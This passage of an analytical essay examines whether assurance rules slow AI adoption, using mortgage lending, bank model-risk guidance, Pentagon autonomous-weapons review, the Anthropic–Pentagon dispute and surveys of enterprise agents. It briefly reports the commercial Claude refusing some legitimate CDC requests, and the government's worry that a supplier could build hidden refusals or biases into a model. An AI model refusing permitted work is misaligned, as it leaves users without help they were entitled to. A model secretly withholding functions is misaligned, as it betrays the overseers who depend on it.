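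The premium may reflect convenience, but Buchak and colleagues don't rule out that fintech lenders are simply better at charging more to people who will pay it. The premium also depends heavily on Quicken Loans and shrinks when they exclude it. Among FHA borrowers, who tend to have less money and watch prices more closely, fintech loans seem to have been about three basis points cheaper than those of other shadow banks.

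Lighter regulation did little to lower prices. Conventional shadow banks charged only about three basis points less than banks, so they probably gained customers mostly because banks had withdrawn.

Shadow banks' loans were hardly riskier than banks' loans. Within two years, their borrowers had fallen at least 60 days behind on payments only about 0.02 percentage points more often than comparable bank borrowers. Fintech lenders' borrowers did about as well as banks' borrowers. These figures cover only loans made from 2010 to 2013 and sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and set standards for the loans they buy. Defaults may have been so similar because these buyers still checked the loans, even though the lenders faced fewer checks than banks. Riskier loans without such a buyer could turn out differently.

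Fintech lenders may also have given African American and Hispanic borrowers better access to mortgages and fairer prices, as a study by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, cited by Buchak and colleagues, suggests. Buchak and colleagues decline to judge whether the overall shift was harmful. Shadow banks don't put insured deposits at risk, but they rely heavily on government guarantees. In 2015, nearly 80% of fintech lenders' mortgages had some public backing.

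### Similar shifts in other loans

In *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, Seru (2019), one of Buchak's co-authors, describes the same pattern in other kinds of lending. Shadow banks' share of funding for syndicated loans, in which several lenders jointly finance one company, rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014. They expanded most where banks faced higher capital requirements.

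Personal loans provide a cleaner test. In 2011, a change in accounting rules forced banks to bring more than $600 billion of assets back onto their books, which tightened their capital requirements. In counties where the affected banks operated, applications to online peer-to-peer lenders rose by 25% and the amount requested rose by 39%. The increase in applications was tiny in absolute terms, about 0.07 per thousand inhabitants.

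Seru also describes guidance that American regulators gave banks in 2013 on how much debt was acceptable in leveraged loans, which go to companies with weak credit ratings. The guidance kept large banks out of the riskiest deals, and shadow banks took over some of those deals. By 2017, four prominent shadow banks together had more than 10% of the market. Regulators have since reversed parts of the guidance. Seru doesn't compare more and less affected banks here, so this case is weaker evidence than the one on personal loans.

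Tighter rules alone aren't enough to move lending to fintech firms. European banks also faced higher capital requirements, but by 2019 fintech firms had made little progress in retail banking there. Seru attributes this to the firms' lack of customer transaction data, which banks controlled.

### Market shares up to 2026

Shadow banks, or nonbanks, have kept most of what they gained, although estimates of their market share differ. According to S&P Global's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026), nonbanks made 59.2% of mortgages by value in 2025, down from 59.7% in 2024. Ivey's *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q* (2025) reports a rise from 65.2% in 2024 to 66.4% in early 2025. Trade group figures cited by HousingWire show that independent mortgage banks (which, despite their name, take no deposits) increased their share of FHA loans from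 57% in 2010 to 90% in 2025.

The change is clearest in loans for buying a home. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026) finds that banks' share of these loans fell from 42.5% in 2018 to 30.1% in 2025, while mortgage companies' share rose from 44.6% to 64.2%. These later figures don't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of technology, interest rates or banks' own choices, so the 60% estimate can't simply be extended to them.

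Richardson worries that the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods where they take deposits, doesn't apply to mortgage companies, so it covers fewer loans as banks retreat from mortgage lending. Lenders overall rejected about 7% of applications for home purchase loans throughout 2021–2025, but that rate doesn't show whether poorer borrowers fared worse with mortgage companies or had stopped applying.

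Banks also still carry some of the risk, because losses at the shadow banks they lend to can reach them. Their lending to these firms, which take no deposits and include mortgage companies, grew from $417 billion in 2018 to $1.4 trillion in 2025, though many of the firms have no connection to mortgages.

### Why this is only indirect evidence about assurance

A capital rule makes each loan more expensive to hold, and a lawsuit punishes past conduct. Neither requires a bank to show that a model is trustworthy. The closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision comes closest to such a requirement because it replaced a lenient supervisor with stricter ones, but it changed supervision in general rather than scrutiny of models in particular, and it had the smallest effect on market share.

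Assurance also has a different cost structure, since a lender pays to validate each model rather than each loan. Suppose validating a credit model costs $500,000. A lender that uses the model for 1,000 loans pays $500 per loan, and one that uses it for 100,000 pays $5. A validation rule would therefore hurt small banks and discourage frequent updates, but it would hardly reduce lending by a large bank with a stable model.

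A bank that can't validate an AI model may keep lending with an older one. It then uses less AI but need not lose loans, and AI use shifts to fintech firms only if customers prefer what those firms offer. Mortgage data can show where loans went, but not which models lenders used.

Buchak and colleagues found no large bank that met their definition of a fintech lender. Senior bankers told them that banks hesitated to automate lending because they had old computer systems and feared regulators' scrutiny after the "robo-signing" scandals, in which bank staff had signed foreclosure documents without checking them. Meanwhile, fintech lenders were setting interest rates in new ways. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained nearly 25% of the variation in rates at conventional shadow banks, but less than 16% at fintech lenders, which probably used additional data.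 So a less scrutinized group adopted automated lending first, but the bankers' remarks don't show how much of the delay at banks came from scrutiny and how much from old computers.

### What supervisors ask of banks' models

From 2011, the main American standard for banks' models was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Some fintech firms followed it voluntarily. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

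The new guidance describes validation in three parts. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, a bank would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It examines whether the model's data, assumptions and design make sense. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, it can compare the model with others or use methods that show which inputs drive the results.
2. It compares predictions with outcomes, such as the defaults predicted for a group of loans with the defaults that occurred.
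3. It keeps monitoring the model, because a change in the economy or in the kind of customer can make it less accurate.

People with enough expertise, independence and influence to force changes should also challenge the model. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use one before validation if it limits the model's use or monitors it closely. Comparing predictions with outcomes is slow for mortgages, since a borrower may default years after taking out the loan.

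SR 26-2 is much less demanding than it looks from this list. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with unusually complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

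The OCC partly filled the gap for newer AI in November. In *Super Intelligence*, named after the US government's new term for AI, the OCC (2026) gives examiners a framework for reviewing generative AI and agents, including those that help make credit decisions. The level of control depends on what could go wrong and how much the system can do on its own, so a simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

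Banks may not feel that the pressure has eased. By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for their examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A bank that expects such questions has reason to validate its models even without an enforceable rule.

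Bankers have long worried that such questions would discourage new models. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* describes this concern in 2021, when regulators asked banks for information on their use of machine learning. But when the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) proposed ways to promote AI adoption, it accepted the principles of the existing guidance and asked regulators to clarify how they apply to AI. This suggests that uncertainty was a bigger problem for its members than validation itself, much as it was for makers of medical devices.

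### AI adoption at banks and fintech firms

Lenders outside banking still face some checks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits any lender from discriminating and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Mortgage companies also need state licences, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can take action against a lender that sells them loans below their standards. But SR 26-2 is addressed to banks, so no federal bank examiner asks a mortgage company how it validated its credit model.

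If this difference mattered, fintech firms should use more AI than banks. They do, according to a survey in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. It found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI, with fintech firms ahead of incumbents such as banks. The sample included 203 fintech firms and 149 incumbents, along with AI vendors and regulators (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*).

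Neither the survey nor the studies of shadow banks isolate the effect of model validation rules. Fintech firms are often younger, have fewer old systems to replace and may have chosen their business because they wanted to use such technology. The survey's respondents came from around the world, so many of the incumbents were never subject to American guidance.

The April 2026 changes might allow a better test. Researchers could compare banks just below the $30 billion threshold with those just above it, to see whether the smaller ones adopted more AI models and won back customers from fintech lenders. Any difference might be small, because the guidance is no longer enforceable for the larger banks either, and examiners now ask banks of all sizes about AI.

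### Lending through a partner bank

A fintech firm can also lend without leaving the banking system, by working with a bank. A typical arrangement has three steps:

1. The fintech firm finds the customer and scores the application with its own software, under lending criteria that the bank has approved.
2. The bank makes the loan under its own licence.
3. The bank keeps the loan or sells it, often within days, to the fintech firm or to investors.

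The bank's licence spares the fintech firm much of the work of getting its own licence in each state. It can also allow higher interest rates, because a bank may generally charge customers in other states the rate permitted in its home state. Cambridge Judge Business School cites a global study in which 84% of fintech firms worked with traditional financial institutions, though not always on loans.

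In these partnerships, official data may record a bank loan even though a fintech firm's model effectively made the decision. In principle, the model comes under bank supervision, because the Federal Reserve's guidance also covers models from outside suppliers. The bank should understand how the model works, validate it and monitor its results, although the supplier may refuse to share the code or data. A fintech firm's model can therefore get more scrutiny in a partnership than it would if the firm lent alone.

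How much scrutiny a fintech firm's model gets depends on its partner bank. Many banks that specialise in these partnerships are far below the guidance's $30 billion threshold, and a small bank that earns most of its fees from one fintech firm may be reluctant to reject that firm's model. The guidance can also cover small banks that rely heavily on complex models, but it can't be enforced against them.

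### Synapse and the missing records

The failure of Synapse Financial Technologies shows what can go wrong when a bank relies on another firm's records. Synapse connected fintech apps that offered savings and payment accounts with the banks that held the money. It didn't make loans or depend on AI. The banks often pooled customers' money, and Synapse's ledger recorded how much belonged to each person.

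Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month, its banks lost access to its systems, and more than 100,000 people could no longer withdraw their money. The banks' records and Synapse's ledger didn't match. The court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks held $65–96 million less than customers were owed. Deposit insurance didn't cover the shortfall, because it pays when a bank fails, and none had.

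To prevent this, the banks needed to compare their balances with Synapse's ledger every day and keep their own list of who owned what. Validating a credit model would not have prevented it. In September 2024, the FDIC proposed a rule that would require banks to keep ownership records for pooled accounts and reconcile them daily, even when another firm maintains the ledger.

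## What happened when assurance slowed the purchase of military AI?

Unlike banks, which answer to outside regulators, the US Department of Defense writes most of the rules for its own weapons. If a check takes too long, the department can change the rule, waive it or find another supplier. In February 2026 it broke with Anthropic, an AI company that had refused two military uses of its language model Claude, and relied on other developers. In June, President Trump ordered the department to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons, though it is not clear that this policy had ever slowed a purchase.

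### Which weapons need approval

The policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A missile that an operator fires at a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but a drone that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

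The directive applies to both kinds, but not to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. A language model that only analyses intelligence or suggests targets probably doesn't count as a weapon. It could still contribute to a mistaken attack, although nobody has established whether AI contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. The Defense Department's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person may satisfy this by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

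Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means operational use as opposed to tests and experiments:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
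| **Human judgement** | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and tactics allow for it |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests have assessed how well and how reliably the weapon works |
| **Failures** | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety features are in place, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
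| **Law** | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The testing requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the military uses. The service that buys a weapon checks its hardware and software, then tests it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers also look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, further tests must show that the safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. A small update therefore doesn't restart the whole approval, which eases the problem of certificates going out of date.

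The directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, because a weapon that never fired would be the safest but couldn't do its job. It sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials have to judge for each weapon how much evidence is enough.

### Exemptions and the waiver for urgent need

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
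- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment and not people
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is therefore exempt. Commanders would need senior approval to send the same gun forward to hunt enemy vehicles on its own.

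Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review. But the exemption gives manufacturers a reason to build weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, since these avoid two rounds of approval. Such weapons would get less scrutiny but might well be safer, because a person still chooses the targets. The risk arises if someone later adds an autonomous mode through a software update. The directive requires senior approval for that change, but only people inside the military are likely to notice if nobody obtains it.

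In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials in the table can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing section, so the service still has to test the weapon. But with a waiver, the weapon can be used without senior officials first confirming that the tests were adequate. Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon must notify Congress of every waiver.

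### No public case of a delayed weapon

No public record shows that this review delayed a particular weapon. Senior officials haven't confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

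This doesn't prove that the review causes no delay. The relevant files may be secret, and a programme manager who expects a difficult review may drop a project before submitting it. But anyone who blames the directive for slow deployment is relying on argument rather than a documented case.

The 2023 revision may have made approval easier to navigate. It includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review, names an office to receive requests, and sets up a working group that can advise a military service on whether its weapon needs the review and what problems might come up. The evidence on medical devices also favoured clearer instructions of this kind. But without approval times from before and after 2023, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the instructions worked.

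The Pentagon probably has much of the information needed to find out. The directive calls for officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt from review, once before development and once before fielding. If exemptions became more common after the military tightened the review, while similar weapons outside its scope showed no such change, that would suggest a shift. Congress is also due to receive annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

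### Fewer testers and a 90-day deadline

The loosening began in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, by about half. The office approves the operational test plans of major weapons programmes and judges whether the weapons meet the standards. The directive's requirements stayed the same, so the remaining staff must either take longer over each weapon or examine it less closely. If they examine it less closely, more depends on the military services, which want to buy the weapons they test. CDEI's warning about suppliers that test their own products also applies to the services.

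On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy for military AI with a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which means suppliers can't prohibit uses that the law allows.

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and required a yearly review of the directive to keep up with changes in AI. The memorandum's broader purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, and it reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

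The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised text is publicly known, so it is not yet possible to judge whether the Pentagon shortened the tests, widened the exemptions or left both alone. It may still have met the deadline. Hegseth must inform the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but this duty doesn't extend to the public.

A new version could also clear up old confusion without weakening the checks. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Congress may also set its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

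### The case for speed and Gallego's objections

The Pentagon argues that its enemies won't wait for its procedures. When Hegseth ordered faster work on defences against drones, a spokesperson said the Pentagon's counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Two days earlier, Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology.

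The argument has merit, because delay can also lead to deaths. A base without a working defence against drones is in danger every day, and a weapon that takes years to approve may face drones its designers had never seen. The US government also said in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians. If so, slow approval could lead to more civilian deaths. But only testing can show whether a particular weapon is that accurate.

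Counter-drone weapons also give little reason to loosen the senior review. Many of them are already exempt because they defend a base, target equipment and operate under an operator's supervision. If they arrive late, the cause is probably another part of the purchasing system, such as budgets, contracts or production.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, set out the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego objected to the "compressed" deadline and doubted that it left enough time to analyse the risks. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host American forces. A host country might then restrict the use of its bases or airspace. An enemy that knew this could try to cause such an attack by manipulating a weapon that the military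 had fielded too quickly.

By this reasoning, testing protects deployment as well as people. In an invented example, skipping a six-month test lets the military use a weapon from ten bases half a year earlier, a gain of 60 base-months. If an accident then leads the host country to close four of the bases for two years, the military loses 96 base-months. The early start still gives more use on average if the probability of such an accident is below 62.5%, but this comparison doesn't count deaths.

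Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had studied enemies' plans to exploit accidents. He requested answers by 26 June. The letter's warnings apply only if the revision significantly reduces safeguards. Like the Pentagon's case for speed, they are predictions about weapons whose test results are mostly secret.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

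While the government was loosening its requirements, it was also in a dispute with a supplier that had set some of its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail, and most of that account is undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, with those limits in place.

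In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that the limits on Claude's use came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the military's expertise. Anthropic also objected to surveillance, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

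Anthropic warned that its product was not good enough for a task, and the buyer wanted the freedom to use it anyway. Normally the buyer asks for evidence that a product works and the supplier tries to provide it. Unlike sellers in a lemons market, Anthropic disclosed a weakness at the risk of losing a large customer. That risk makes the warning more credible, although the company also benefits from a reputation for caution.

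### Should the law or the supplier set the limits?

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon held that the law sets limits on the military and that elected leaders, not companies, decide how to act within them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

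The practical side of this argument is stronger than the constitutional one. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. The government also had an example of a model hindering legitimate work, because the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic helped fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were deliberate.

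But the word "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power. Anthropic had written limits on Claude's use, but it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

A contract for "any lawful use" also lets the permitted uses expand whenever the government relaxes its own rules. No American policy prohibits autonomous weapons. The main restraint is Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon can revise it or waive the senior review it requires. Anthropic's limits would have stayed in place until both sides agreed to change them.

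### From a contract dispute to a supply-chain risk

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

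Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

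Congress had created this power to protect military computer systems from sabotage by an adversary. Michael's justification was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can only replace it by supplying a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for use. Without Anthropic's supervision, they give the new model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

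The government then argued that Anthropic might build its own moral views into a model before delivering it. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the difference was how much the government trusted Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws:

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
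|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **First decision** | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The judge also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon had ignored required procedures. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

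The appeals court gave more weight to military judgement from the start. When it refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao issued the order (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The same three judges decided the case in September, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

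The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. It didn't overturn the California decision, which concerned a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

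The judges disagreed partly about what testing can achieve. Lin noted that the Pentagon had never explained why its own tests wouldn't reveal a hidden bias. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points are reasonable. Tests can't cover every input, so a buyer has to rely partly on the supplier's honesty.

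But the same uncertainty applies to every replacement. A rival that accepts all the Pentagon's terms may be less likely to withhold a function on purpose, though accepting them does not make its model less likely to mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle. Anthropic and the two judges agreed that Claude was unpredictable, but Anthropic saw this as a reason to rule out certain uses, while the judges saw it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic.

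### Did the replacements face less scrutiny?

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon also reached agreements with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and with other developers. The Pentagon changed suppliers, but the new ones were not necessarily less scrutinized.

Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had a high-level certification for government cloud services. The Pentagon's plan to remove Claude within 180 days might have pressured it to approve replacements faster. But the other companies may have started their own vetting long before the dispute, and no comparison is possible without the dates and results of those checks. If the Pentagon tested the new models the way it had tested Claude, official scrutiny didn't fall.

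OpenAI said its contract had limits similar to Anthropic's. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Both companies had an interest in their own version, since OpenAI wanted to show that it had not given in and Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

The exact wording would help to settle this. A clause that forbids using a model in autonomous weapons in all circumstances is a real additional limit, but one that forbids it only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control adds little to the existing rules, and weakens if the Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09. Hegseth's January order to include "any lawful use" in every AI contract makes the second kind more likely. If OpenAI did obtain firm limits, it is hard to see why the Pentagon couldn't accept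 them from Anthropic, unless, as Judge Lin concluded, the public quarrel mattered more than the terms.

Changing suppliers may make little difference to the scrutiny of most military work. Suppose the Pentagon used Claude for 100 tasks and wanted it for two more, which Anthropic refused. If a rival takes over all 102 and its model goes through the same official tests, the first 100 tasks get as much scrutiny as before. If the rival's contract permits the other two, they go ahead with one check fewer, but that check was a promise Anthropic had no means of enforcing. Any autonomous weapon that used the rival's model would still need testing under the directive, and senior approval unless an exemption or waiver applied.

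The switch was also incomplete. According to news reports cited in the California case, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in spring 2026. The government's measures also moved business unrelated to weapons or surveillance, as one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for an FDA contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients if the measures stayed in force, but it made this forecast to support its own lawsuit.

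The dispute may have a longer-lasting effect on what suppliers tell the military. In a brief for the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. In another brief, trade associations for government contractors said they feared that their members could face similar treatment without formal findings. Neither brief shows that a company has already withheld a warning. But a supplier that knows its model fails at a certain task now has a commercial reason not to mention it. The Pentagon would then have to find the weakness through its own tests, with about half as many people in the office that oversees those tests.

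## Are businesses holding AI agents back or using them unchecked?

A company that wants an AI agent for ordinary office work rarely needs official permission, so it decides how much evidence to ask for. If it has doubts, it can delay the purchase, restrict what the agent may do or have a person approve its actions. Meanwhile, its employees can sign up for AI tools on their own. Surveys have covered both company caution and employees' independent use, though many are small or come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

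### Changes to live systems without human approval

In June, July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked businesses whether they would let an AI agent change code or systems in production (the live systems a business depends on) if the change had passed automated tests but no person had reviewed it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents in August already allowed some such changes or were preparing to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. These figures exclude organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents.

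The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence, and the August survey had 140, about 118 of whom worked for organisations with autonomous agents. If both were random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 12 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 19-point fall. But the respondents were two separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part.

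Another result suggests that the groups differed. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and businesses seldom adopt software that fast. Plumb did check one difference, the share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases, which was 44% in July and 53% in August. These people were more willing than others to skip human review in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. The fall was even steeper among them, from 88% to 61%. Differences in industry or company size could still explain part of the change.

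The June survey, which VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes, helps to show what changed. Its figures appear to cover all 157 respondents, so the table uses August's figures for all 140:

| Production changes on automated tests alone | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allowed for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Planned within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Ruled out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

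With samples of this size, the seven-point fall in current practice could easily be chance, but the 13-point fall in plans is less likely to be. Companies therefore seem to have postponed plans more than they withdrew permissions. Plumb doesn't identify a cause, but it can't have been Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, which came in September, after the August survey.

### Wide use of AI, narrow permissions for agents

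Larger companies that sell or build physical goods seem to be stricter. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. All the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited agents to looking up information. The remaining construction firms gave agents no access. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions, and they required human approval.

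If the 60 executives were split evenly among the three industries, that 5% is one retailer. PYMNTS describes the answers both as limits firms impose and as access they "would grant", so some executives may have been talking about agents they didn't yet have.

By contrast, more than a quarter of VentureBeat's respondents already allowed some unreviewed changes. The difference probably reflects the kind of business and the kind of action. Technology and software companies, the largest group in VentureBeat's June survey, can often reverse a faulty software change, while a wholesaler may not get its money back after an agent orders the wrong goods. Company size alone is a less likely explanation, because the larger companies in the June survey were slightly more willing than the smaller ones to do without human review.

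The companies in the PYMNTS survey used AI for many tasks. Wholesale firms used it for 35 of the 75 tasks listed, and retailers and construction firms for about 31. The companies mostly used AI for research, analysis and drafting, and left it to people to act on the results.

Other surveys found similar caution about autonomy alongside growing use. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025. Three quarters were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 6% fully trusted agents with core processes and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Yet 86% planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. The survey's sponsors, an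 automation company and Amazon's cloud business, benefit if demand appears to be growing.

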